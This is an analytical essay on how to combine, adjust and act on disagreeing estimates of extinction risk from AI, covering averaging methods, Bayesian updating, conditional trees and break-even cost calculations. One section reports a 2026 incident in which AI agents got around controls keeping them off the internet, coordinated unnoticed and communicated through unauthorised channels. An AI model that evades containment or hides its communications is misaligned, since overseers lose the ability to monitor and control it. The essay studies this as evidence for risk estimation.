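In 2022 Karger and colleagues, who run forecasting tournaments, called them "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-run indicators are hard to find. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) adds that tournament questions are much more clearly defined than real situations. An election question has a date and an agreed winner, while someone estimating the risk from AI must first work out which developments matter.

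### Superforecasters or AI experts?

One reason to trust superforecasters is that they have been right more often than other people. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, they make up about 1.5% of the people who volunteer for forecasting tournaments, and their combined forecasts had a Brier score about a quarter lower than those of regular forecasters (lower is more accurate). *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that experts are often poor forecasters even in their own fields. Narayanan and Kapoor would favour superforecasters over experts if they had to choose, but they trust neither group's extinction estimates.

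Many experts have no forecasting record to examine. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, Philip Tetlock explains that prominent people prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility" to numbers because they risk losing status if they are wrong.

But the superforecasters had no advantage over experts in the tournament's short-run results, and they were further off than the experts on AI. The main argument for trusting experts, which Karger gives, is that a track record from ordinary times may be a poor guide when a technology is changing so fast that only people at its frontier can keep up.

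In *AI forecasting two years in*, Jacob Steinhardt (2023) reports that in the tournament's first stage superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH test would exceed 55%. A model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7% to 50%, and by June 2023 the record was almost 70%. Experts did better, though Steinhardt suspects that some knew about Minerva when they answered, which is still an advantage of following a field closely.

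Steinhardt also found that experts predicted AI progress better when they gave formal forecasts and could earn a little money for accuracy than when they spoke informally. A year earlier, he had thought that they underestimated progress even more than generalists did, but he had based that on hallway conversations. A p(doom) offered in an interview is more like those conversations than a formal forecast.

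Another reason for caution is that the participants may not have been typical of their groups. Three superforecasters told Karger they didn't want to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Some of the most worried experts may also have stayed away because they preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

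The AI results are a reason to trust experts more about how quickly AI will improve, and to suspect that superforecasters expected powerful AI too late. They are a much weaker reason to accept the experts' extinction estimates, which were still far above the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. The remaining gap depends on questions such as whether an AI system would attack people and how governments would respond, and knowing how to train a model is little help in predicting government responses. Superforecasters have a good record of predicting what governments do, but neither group has one for predicting what a system more capable than people would do.

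## Forming an estimate from figures that disagree

Someone who has examined several extinction estimates can form her own by combining the figures, allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong, and adjusting the result when new evidence arrives. Each step involves choices that can change the answer several-fold, so she should report those choices along with her estimate.

### Which average to use

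Suppose five equally credible people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They give 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.7% and the median is 3%.

Many forecasters prefer a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% becomes 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying the five people's odds together and taking the fifth root gives about 0.0268. As a probability, that is 0.0268/1.0268, or 2.6%.

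The person who said 50% accounts for 10 of the mean's 12.7 percentage points. The table shows what happens if she withdraws, or if the least worried person says one in a billion instead of 0.1%.

| Rule | All five figures | Without the 50% | With one in a billion instead of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.7% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Median | 3% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.17% |

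A tiny answer barely affects the mean or the median, as in the AI Impacts survey. But the geometric mean of odds falls 15-fold when the least worried person adds a few zeros after the decimal point. This is a serious drawback if people have no stable number in mind when they write down tiny probabilities.

The mean is the right rule if exactly one of the five is correct and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it with the case of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and can't tell which to trust. She should give each a 50% chance of being right, so her own probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%. The two methods can differ much more. If one guide says there is a 50% chance that the ice on a lake will break and another says one in a trillion, the mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about one in a million. Nobody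 should walk on the ice until they know why the first guide is worried.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five people are making noisy guesses at the same number, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Its defenders say it has often been more accurate than the mean on ordinary forecasting questions, though that may not hold for figures that differ 500-fold. The median is a good choice for anyone who suspects that some answers are careless or exaggerated, and most surveys and tournaments report it.

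Real answers can be as spread out as the five in the example. Hanania cites a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates ran from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Figures spread exactly evenly on that scale would have a median of 3.2% and a mean of 14.5%, and a newspaper could report either as the experts' average.

A forecaster can also give people different weights. If she thinks the person who said 50% is less credible than the others, she might give him a weight of 5% instead of 20% and split the rest equally among them, which lowers the mean to 5.7%. Her critics can then dispute that weight, which is more useful than arguing about types of average.

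### How one essay reached 1.6%

Bates wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that wanted to know whether its views on AI were wrong. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if people built artificial general intelligence, and would have considered an estimate below 7% or above 35% a major change.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a chain of steps based on Carlsmith's. Their direct estimates of the chance that out-of-control AI would cause a catastrophe once somebody had built it averaged 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for the individual steps gave 18.7%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

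He reached this result by treating the probability of each step as uncertain. He generated many possible forecasts from the survey answers, then summarised them with the geometric mean of odds. Most of the forecasts were low, because a single low value in a chain makes the whole product low. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, which gives eight combinations.

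| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 10% in seven of the eight combinations and below 1% in four. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a risk of 3.2%, but the arithmetic mean of the risks is 12.5%, which is the chance of disaster if each combination is equally likely to describe the real world.

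Bates's critics made the same point about his essay. The ordinary mean of his simulated forecasts was 9.65%, about six times the headline figure he calculated from the same forecasts. The mean would have left the Future Fund's opinion within its original range, but the headline figure would have overturned it.

A bet shows why the critics prefer the mean for making decisions. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you draw from a bag in which 1% of the balls are red or one in which 60% are red. Your chance of drawing red is 30.5%, the mean of the two figures, so accepting a bet that pays £4 for red and costs £1 otherwise is worthwhile on average. If you used the geometric mean of odds instead, you would put the chance at 11% and wrongly refuse the bet.

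Bates had a "weak preference" for his own average but thought the spread mattered more than any single summary. According to his results, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, with a small chance that it is very high. He concluded that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or very high, for example by studying whether AI will be easy to align. He also denied that 1.6% is negligible. If a doctor told him that donating bone marrow to a stranger carried a 1.6% chance of killing him, he would think very hard before agreeing.

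To use his rule, he also had to change some answers. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the whole average zero, so he replaced every 0% with 1% and every 100% with 99%. As a result, an answer of 0.1% counted as a lower estimate than an answer of 0%.

### When experts have already listened to each other

Averaging assumes that each figure adds information the others don't. Suppose four researchers privately put the risk at 2%, while a famous colleague puts it at 30%. The mean of their private estimates is 7.6%. But the four respect their colleague, so each moves halfway towards her figure and publishes 16%. The mean of the published figures is 18.8%, and her opinion has 60% of the weight in it instead of 20%.

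A journalist who sees four researchers at 16% and one at 30% may think that five experts have independently found the risk to be substantial. If she then adjusts her own estimate to match theirs and publishes it, the next person to collect figures will count the famous researcher again. The best remedy is to average people's private impressions. If only adjusted figures are available, it helps to ask who influenced whom and to count a group whose members share opinions with each other as one or two estimates.

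When experts have independent evidence, the right estimate can be higher than any of theirs. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 10% probability of extinction, and each then finds a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Each now says 31%. If the two pieces of evidence are unrelated, someone who knows about both should say 64%. The estimate should stay at 31% if both forecasters relied on the same report instead. Most of the evidence about extinction from AI is public, so agreement between experts is usually weaker evidence than it would be if they had made separate discoveries.

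### Allowing for a model that may be wrong

A model's estimate needs an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this, in which "sound" and "flawed" describe the argument behind the estimate:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.1%. A forecaster is 90% sure the model is sound, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it isn't. Her estimate should be 0.1% × 0.9 + 5% × 0.1, or 0.59%, almost six times the model's figure. About 85% of her total comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The total would be 0.19% if she put the risk in that case at 1%, and 2.09% if she put it at 20%.

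Ord and colleagues suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, the model and the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

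Flaws like these are common enough that the chance of one can far exceed a tiny estimated risk. If every medical journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers might be retracted, according to a statistical model that Ord and colleagues cite. Before an American particle collider began operating, physicists calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

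The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so finding a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater.

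A forecaster can reduce her doubt about a model by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Physicists did this for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and similar charged black holes from natural collisions would already have done visible damage. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars suggested that such black holes couldn't consume the Earth quickly.

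Doubt about a model should raise a very low estimate more often than it lowers it, because there is far more room above 0.1% than below it. For middling estimates, doubt should raise the figure about as often as it lowers it, and for very high estimates it should usually lower it. If an argument implies a 95% chance of extinction, and a forecaster is 70% sure of the argument and would otherwise say 5%, her estimate should be 68%.

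A forecaster should make this allowance before averaging the figures. If the 0.1% among the five figures came from the model above, she could replace it with 0.59%. The median would stay at 3% and the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 2.6% to 3.7%. She should first check that whoever supplied the figure hadn't already allowed for errors, because allowing for them again would count the same doubt twice.

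### Adjusting the estimate when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule says how much new evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if disaster is coming ÷ chance of the evidence if it isn't)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster starts at 3%, which is odds of 3 to 97, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely if disaster is coming as if it isn't. Her new odds are 9 to 97, or about 8.5%. Moving from 0.4% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about 28.

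Alarming evidence can still have a likelihood ratio close to one. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) mentions reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, so Anthropic might well have included the warning whether or not disaster was coming.

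The absence of an event is also evidence. Suppose a certain accident has a 90% chance of happening by 2030 in a world heading for disaster and a 30% chance in a safe one. Reaching 2030 without the accident is then one-seventh as likely in the first world as in the second (10% against 70%), which would reduce a 3% estimate of disaster to about 0.4%.

The choice of average matters here too. If all five people in the earlier example see evidence with a likelihood ratio of three, the geometric mean of odds rises from 2.6% to 7.4%, whether they update before or after averaging. Updating each person's figure and then taking the mean gives 22%, while updating the mean itself gives 30%. These results differ because the five people should no longer have equal weight. The evidence was more likely on the worried people's view, so it should increase trust in them as well as raise each person's figure.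 Reweighting the updated figures to reflect this gives 30%, the same as updating the mean.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 justify a large increase

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the obvious candidate for evidence that should change people's minds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls it the first known case in which a company lost control of its AI so badly that the AI did something that would have been a serious felony if a person had done it. One of the outside investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

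The case for a high likelihood ratio is that the attack involved several things a takeover would require. More than a thousand agents coordinated unnoticed for days and did things their developers hadn't intended. If companies can't contain today's agents, they may find it much harder to contain more capable ones.

Sceptics can answer that the attack was also fairly likely in a world where AI never kills everyone. The models were being tested for hacking ability, with reduced safeguards. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the systems were still under human control, and that their handlers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) gives one reason to worry more, that the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than expected. It also gives two reasons to worry less, that supposedly inferior Chinese cyber-defence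 seems to have worked well and that, as far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed. It calls the net effect indeterminate and complains that few people paid attention to the reassuring parts.

The ratio has an upper limit because the chance of the attack in a world heading for disaster can't exceed 100%. A ratio of 28 therefore requires the chance in a safe world to have been at most one in 28, or 3.6%. Anyone who thinks a safe world had a 30% chance of producing such an attack can't use a ratio above 3.3, which would raise 0.4% to only 1.3%.

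For the same reason, people who expected the attack shouldn't change their estimates much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* says the attack went from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Someone who had put the chance of such an attack at 90% and the chance of extinction at 3% can now raise the extinction estimate to at most 3.3%, which is 3% divided by 0.9.

A much larger change can be reasonable for someone whose low estimate depended on such attacks not happening. Suppose she was 97% sure that AI agents would never break out on their own. She put the risk of extinction at 0.1% if she was right and 10% if she was wrong, which comes to 0.4% overall. If the attack convinces her that she was wrong, she should move to 10%. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a somewhat similar change of mind. Its author had found the arguments for AI risk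 convincing on paper but, deep down, doubted that people could lose control of AI within a few years, until the attack made the danger feel real. A change in feeling may correct an estimate that was too low, but it isn't evidence beyond the attack itself.

Before the July attack, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had asked superforecasters and worried experts, in *Conditional Trees*, how various developments would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. One was an incident by 2030 in which a leading company's AI did something its designers hadn't intended, and an inquiry found that it had, or may have, deceived the people in charge of it. The July attack comes close to this description if concealed communication counts as deception.

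| Development | Superforecasters' chance that it happens | Effect on their estimate | Experts' chance that it happens | Effect on their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI incident, by 2030 | 32% | × 3.2 | 66% | × 1.1 |
| Developers have to shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | × 2.4 | 54% | × 1.4 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds badly, by 2050 | 6% | × 23 | Not asked | Not asked |

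For starting probabilities as low as the superforecasters', these multipliers are almost the same as likelihood ratios. A deceptive incident would raise the superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk from 0.25% to about 0.8%. The same incident would raise the experts' average only from 17% to about 18% or 19%, partly because they already expected it. Even an AI disaster that killed a million people, followed by an ineffective response, would have a likelihood ratio slightly below the 28 needed to raise an estimate from 0.4% to 10%.

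These answers came from only eight superforecasters and a handful of experts, and people may react differently when an event actually happens. But the answers suggest a ratio between one and three is reasonable for the July attack. A forecaster who uses a much higher ratio should explain why she thought the attack so unlikely in a safe world.

She also needs to check whether the figures she is updating already reflect the attack. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey can't reflect it, but Evan Hubinger gave his figure two months after the attack and had presumably taken it into account. Raising his 10% because of the attack would count the attack twice.

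### Conditional trees

It is better to decide in advance what would change an estimate, because once an event has happened, people can easily persuade themselves that it confirms what they already thought. A conditional tree helps with this. It is a diagram that starts with today's estimate, branches according to whether some nearer-term event happens, and gives a new estimate at the end of each branch.

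Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of human extinction at 3%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 and would raise her estimate to 8% if it happened. That possibility accounts for 0.2 × 8%, or 1.6 percentage points, of her 3%. The remaining 1.4 points must come from the 80% chance that there is no such accident, so her estimate should fall to 1.4% ÷ 0.8, or 1.75%, if 2030 arrives without one. If she thinks 1.75% is too low, at least one of her other numbers is wrong.

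McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot. The interviewees usually described a sequence, such as a warning sign in 2030, a stronger one in 2050 and another in 2070. Question writers turned these into 75 forecasting questions with precise criteria. For example, a vague worry about AI locking people out of their own affairs became a question about several possibilities, including AI systems stopping at least 5% of a democracy's adult citizens from voting in a national election.

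A likely event that would change an estimate slightly can be more useful to watch for than an unlikely one that would change it a lot. Suppose a forecaster whose estimate is 3% considers two events. The first has a 2% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 30%. The second has a 40% chance and would raise it to 6%. Her estimate would fall to about 2.4% if the first didn't happen, and to 1% if the second didn't. On average, the first changes her estimate by 1.1 percentage points and the second by 2.4. McCaslin and colleagues used a more complicated measure based on the same idea, called value of information. By that measure, the questions from their interviews that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

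Questions about alignment mattered more to the experts than to the superforecasters, as in the 2023 debate between sceptics and worried experts. A government that tracks only AI's abilities and AI investment could therefore miss the signs that worried experts consider most important.

The researchers also combined several events in one tree. In one version, the superforecasters' average estimate started at 0.94%. It would rise to 6.2% if experts came to believe that extinction-level pathogens would soon be cheap to make and AI also killed over a million people without the world responding well. If neither happened, it would fall by about half.

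Averages can also mislead. The question about AI restricting people's voting, money or movement multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 13.4 on average, but one of the eight would have raised his estimate a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, and the other seven would hardly have raised theirs. The group's average risk estimate rose from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in the later tree, mainly because two people roughly quadrupled their figures, while five others didn't change theirs.

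Many participants struggled with conditional forecasts, and their first answers broke Carlsmith's rule for consistent forecasters. The survey included a check for this mistake and a prompt to try again. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and researchers have little evidence on how good people are at conditional forecasting. A tree of these forecasts is most reliable as a record of what someone believes today, which they can compare with their reaction when the event occurs.

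### Reporting the result

Suppose a forecaster takes the median of the five figures and decides that the July attack was 1.5 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not. Her estimate is 4.4%. A forecaster who used the geometric mean of odds and a ratio of one would get 2.6%, and one who used the mean and a ratio of three would get 30%. The three forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and still publish estimates that differ more than tenfold.

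She can prevent most misunderstandings by publishing the details along with the number.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | AI causes the death of every human, including through deliberate misuse |
| Date | By the end of 2100 |
| Condition | None; the figure allows for the new laws and safety work she expects |
| Estimate and range | About 4%, or 3% to 30% with other reasonable choices of average and likelihood ratio |
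| Own impression | 8% before she took account of other people's figures |
| Sources | Five estimates from before July 2026, combined by their median |
| What would change it | A serious loss of control over AI by 2030, to which she gives a 10% chance, would raise it to 12%; otherwise it would fall to about 3% |

The range in the table shows how much her estimate depends on her method. She should say that she isn't 90% sure the range contains the true risk, because many readers will assume she is. She should also round her estimate. Writing "4.4%" would suggest that she can distinguish it from 4.3%, even though a different type of average could have tripled the estimate.

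Readers can use her own impression of 8% if they want to combine it with other private impressions, but the adjusted 4% is more useful to someone who wants a single figure.

If she changes her estimate later, she should say whether the cause was an event, a better argument or a new method. A rise from 4% to 12% after the accident she described would be the change she had promised, but readers would learn nothing new about AI if the same rise came from switching from the median to the mean.

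## Deciding what to do when the figure is not trusted

Many people would distrust any extinction estimate, however well explained, but still want governments and researchers to act on the danger. They reason that even a small chance of so large a loss matters. That reasoning justifies some measures but not others, depending on what they cost and how much of the risk they remove.

### People who discount the number but not the danger

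Until recently Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI. He now advises the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, is setting up. Gowers thinks its work would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

His argument requires an estimate of the reduction but not of the risk itself, although the reduction can't be larger than the risk. If the risk is 0.38%, as superforecasters estimated in 2022, mathematicians would have to remove about a quarter of it to achieve the reduction Gowers imagines. If it is 10%, they would have to remove only a hundredth. Tsimerman himself expects that a treaty to slow AI development would do far more than mathematics. But even a reduction a thousand times smaller than that would save more than 8,000 lives in expectation, which is a lot for one research institute.

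*We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, argues that the percentages create an "illusion of precision", but that even minuscule odds are worth discussing because the consequences would be so large. Gary Marcus thought Jacob Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found Coxon's account of the two companies "disconcerting (and plausible)", according to Talking Points Memo.

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (also published as *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*), says that philosophers who dismiss the danger may be confident that the risk is negligible, or may think we should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both views unreasonable. He thinks research and precautions are urgent if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving. The risk of extinction could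 be lower than 1%, since someone who expected humanity to survive such a technology nine times out of ten would put it at 0.1%.

Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with such different estimates, and recommends an article by the economist Scott Sumner on how outsiders should assess p(doom). One of Hanania's readers replied that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, since in either case we should try to make extinction hundreds or thousands of times less likely. That goal is far more ambitious than founding an institute or holding a discussion, so it needs a stronger justification.

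### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability of disaster above which a protective measure is worth its cost:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of the lives at stake)

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. The figure reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not the amount for which they would sell their lives. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

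At that value, the lives of 8.3 billion people are worth $83 quadrillion, or $83,000 trillion. The table shows the break-even probability for three measures that would each cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. It compares these probabilities with the tournament medians for superforecasters (0.4%) and AI experts (3%), and with Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%.

| Cost of the measure | Compared with the world's yearly output | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.4%? | At 3%? | At 10%? |
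|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Less than a thousandth | 0.001% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $12 trillion | About a tenth | 0.14% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $500 trillion | About four times as much | 6% | No | No | Yes |

The first measure might be a large research programme, and the third might be a long halt to AI development, whose main drawback would be the loss of growth and medical advances. Superforecasters and experts could both support the first two measures without agreeing on the risk, but they would have to become much more worried to support the third.

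The same calculation shows when Hanania's reader is right. People who say 2% and people who say 17% should agree about a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth if it costs less than $166 trillion, and disagree if it costs between $166 trillion and about $1,400 trillion.

We can also work out how wrong a figure could be without changing the decision. The $100 billion measure would still be worthwhile if the experts' 3% were about 2,500 times too high, but the $12 trillion measure would be worthwhile only if the 3% were no more than about 20 times too high. These margins matter because the wording of a question can change people's answers enormously.

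In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if the risk really were 1%, governments should spend vastly more on reducing it and consider measures as extreme as stopping AI development. They object to officials relying on the number because it would justify such drastic action and has so little support. For a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, a 1% risk justifies spending up to $83 trillion, while a 0.01% risk justifies only $830 billion.

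Officials don't necessarily use the numbers this way. Lina Khan, then head of the American Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. On the same assumptions, that figure would justify spending ten years of the world's output to cut the risk by a tenth. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would call someone a techno-optimist only if that person's figure were about a thousand times lower.

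### Changing the value of a life and the effect of the measure

The $10 million figure comes from a rich country. If the value of a life were proportional to income, the world average would be less than $2 million, since average income is about $14,000 worldwide and $85,000 in the United States. Many people find it offensive to put a lower value on poorer people's lives, but the figure is supposed to measure what people would give up to be safer, and $83 quadrillion is nearly 700 years of the world's output.

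The table shows how the break-even probabilities change.

| Value of a life | Share of the risk removed | $100 billion | $12 trillion | $500 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Half | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| $10 million | A tenth | 0.001% | 0.14% | 6% |
| $10 million | A hundredth | 0.01% | 1.4% | 60% |
| $2 million | Half | 0.001% | 0.14% | 6% |
| $2 million | A tenth | 0.006% | 0.7% | 30% |
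| $2 million | A hundredth | 0.06% | 7% | Never worth it |

If a life is worth $2 million, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% is no longer high enough to justify spending $12 trillion to cut the risk by a tenth. But if a life is worth $10 million and a long halt would remove half the risk, the experts' estimate of 3% is high enough to justify the halt.

A tenfold error about a measure's effect changes the answer as much as a tenfold error about the risk. But forecasters have published many estimates of the risk and far fewer of how much a particular law or research programme would reduce it.

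Jones had to guess at these effects to estimate how much the United States should spend. His main case assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, of which money could remove at most half, and spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter. The best choice in his model is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. That figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, to 5.9% if money could remove only a fifth of the risk, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. Across 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them.

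The 15.8% spending figure is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending that much would cost the average American about $134,000 over the decade and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only about $33,000 at that value. The March 2025 version of the model seems to measure the value of life in years of income but spending in ten-year blocks, which would understate the cost of safety by a factor of about ten.

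Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. Removing a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, or roughly 5% of national output every year for two decades. He also points out that Americans gave up almost 4% of a year's output during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the ideal amount. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he can't tell people exactly what the right number is.

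If his assumption about what money can achieve were true worldwide, $100 billion would remove only about 0.03% of the risk instead of 10%. The break-even probability would rise from 0.001% to about 0.4%, and it would then matter whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. So the probability estimate can be ignored only if a measure costs little relative to how much risk it removes.

The break-even probability also depends on whose lives a government counts. If the United States paid for a measure and counted only its own 340 million people, every break-even probability in the tables would be about 24 times higher. In a ministerial paper, the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this as one reason why governments are likely to underinvest in preventing extinction. Safety is a global public good, so a country that pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else. Another reason the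 Treasury gives is that future generations would benefit but can't pay or vote.

### Measures that could raise the risk

Some measures might make extinction more likely. Suppose a law has a 10% chance of halving the risk, a 20% chance of increasing it by a quarter, and otherwise does nothing. On average it leaves the risk unchanged, so no p(doom) is high enough to justify it, even if it costs nothing. If it raised the risk on average, a higher p(doom) would strengthen the case against it.

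Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A law could plausibly do this by slowing careful companies while careless ones carried on elsewhere, or by leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few people. *We're all going to die?* describes the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who argued that treating existential threats as matters of national security can make them worse. For example, a government that fears a rival's AI may rush to build its own.

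These are reasons to examine a particular restriction, but they don't show that restrictions in general do harm. If nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is also hard to be confident that a restriction would increase it.

### Benefits people would lose by waiting

If AI would lead to better medicine, a halt could also lead to deaths by delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually halve that number, delaying it by a year could lead to 30 million more deaths, equal to about 0.36% of the people alive today. The delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.36 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% might believe that an extra year of safety work could do that, but someone who puts it at 0.4% would have to believe that one year could remove nine-tenths of the risk.

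This calculation assumes that AI would certainly bring those medical benefits. If the chance were only 20%, the delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. The calculation also leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity died out.

In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for AI that raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found, to his surprise, that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, which summarises and extends that paper, adds the possibilities that people could pause AI to work on safety and that the economy could grow without it. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since people who wait can still have most of the benefits later.

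Other economists disagree about whether to hurry. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face great danger but too poor to spend enough on safety. In that case, faster growth could be safer because it would shorten the dangerous period.

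### Pascal's wager and tiny probabilities

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they might give up on earth. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in the AI safety community. Some people count everyone who might ever live, so they see extinction as an almost unlimited loss and think preventing it should always be society's top priority.

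If the loss really were infinite, the break-even probability would be zero and the formula would be useless for choosing between measures, because a programme that halved the risk and one that cut it by a trillionth would both have infinite value. Large finite stakes also cause trouble, because anyone who multiplies them by small probabilities can be exploited. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a huge reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile.

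Counting future people also removes most of the limits on what a government could demand. If a trillion lives are at stake instead of 8.3 billion, the break-even probability for the $500 trillion measure falls from 6% to 0.05%, below even the superforecasters' figure. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on such reasoning because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They also think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

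The tables above count only people alive now, so they avoid the worst of this problem. A probability of 0.4% is also not tiny. It is about the chance of getting eight heads in a row with a fair coin, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

The objection is stronger if the true risk could be one in a million. The formula would still justify spending $8.3 billion on a measure that cut the risk by a tenth, and it would justify the same spending against an alien invasion that someone thought equally likely. A government that accepted a thousand such claims would spend $8.3 trillion, mostly on dangers that don't exist. It should therefore ask for some evidence of the danger and a reason to think the measure would work. AI meets both requirements better than an alien invasion, which nobody knows how to make a tenth less likely, because people are building AI systems, can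 study how they fail and can change how they are built.

### Doubt about low figures as well as high ones

Someone who distrusts every estimate has to distrust the very low ones too. Suppose an official is 95% sure that the risk is zero but accepts a 5% chance that the experts' estimate of 3% is right. Her own figure should then be 0.15%, just enough to justify the $12 trillion measure. To reject the $100 billion measure, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the risk is zero.

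Doubt has the opposite effect on the case for a long halt. A second official takes Hubinger's 10% seriously but thinks there is an even chance that he is wrong and the risk is close to zero. Averaging the two possibilities gives her about 5%, which is below the 6% needed to justify the $500 trillion halt. Someone who is unsure whom to believe will therefore tend to support measures with a low break-even probability and oppose those with a high one.

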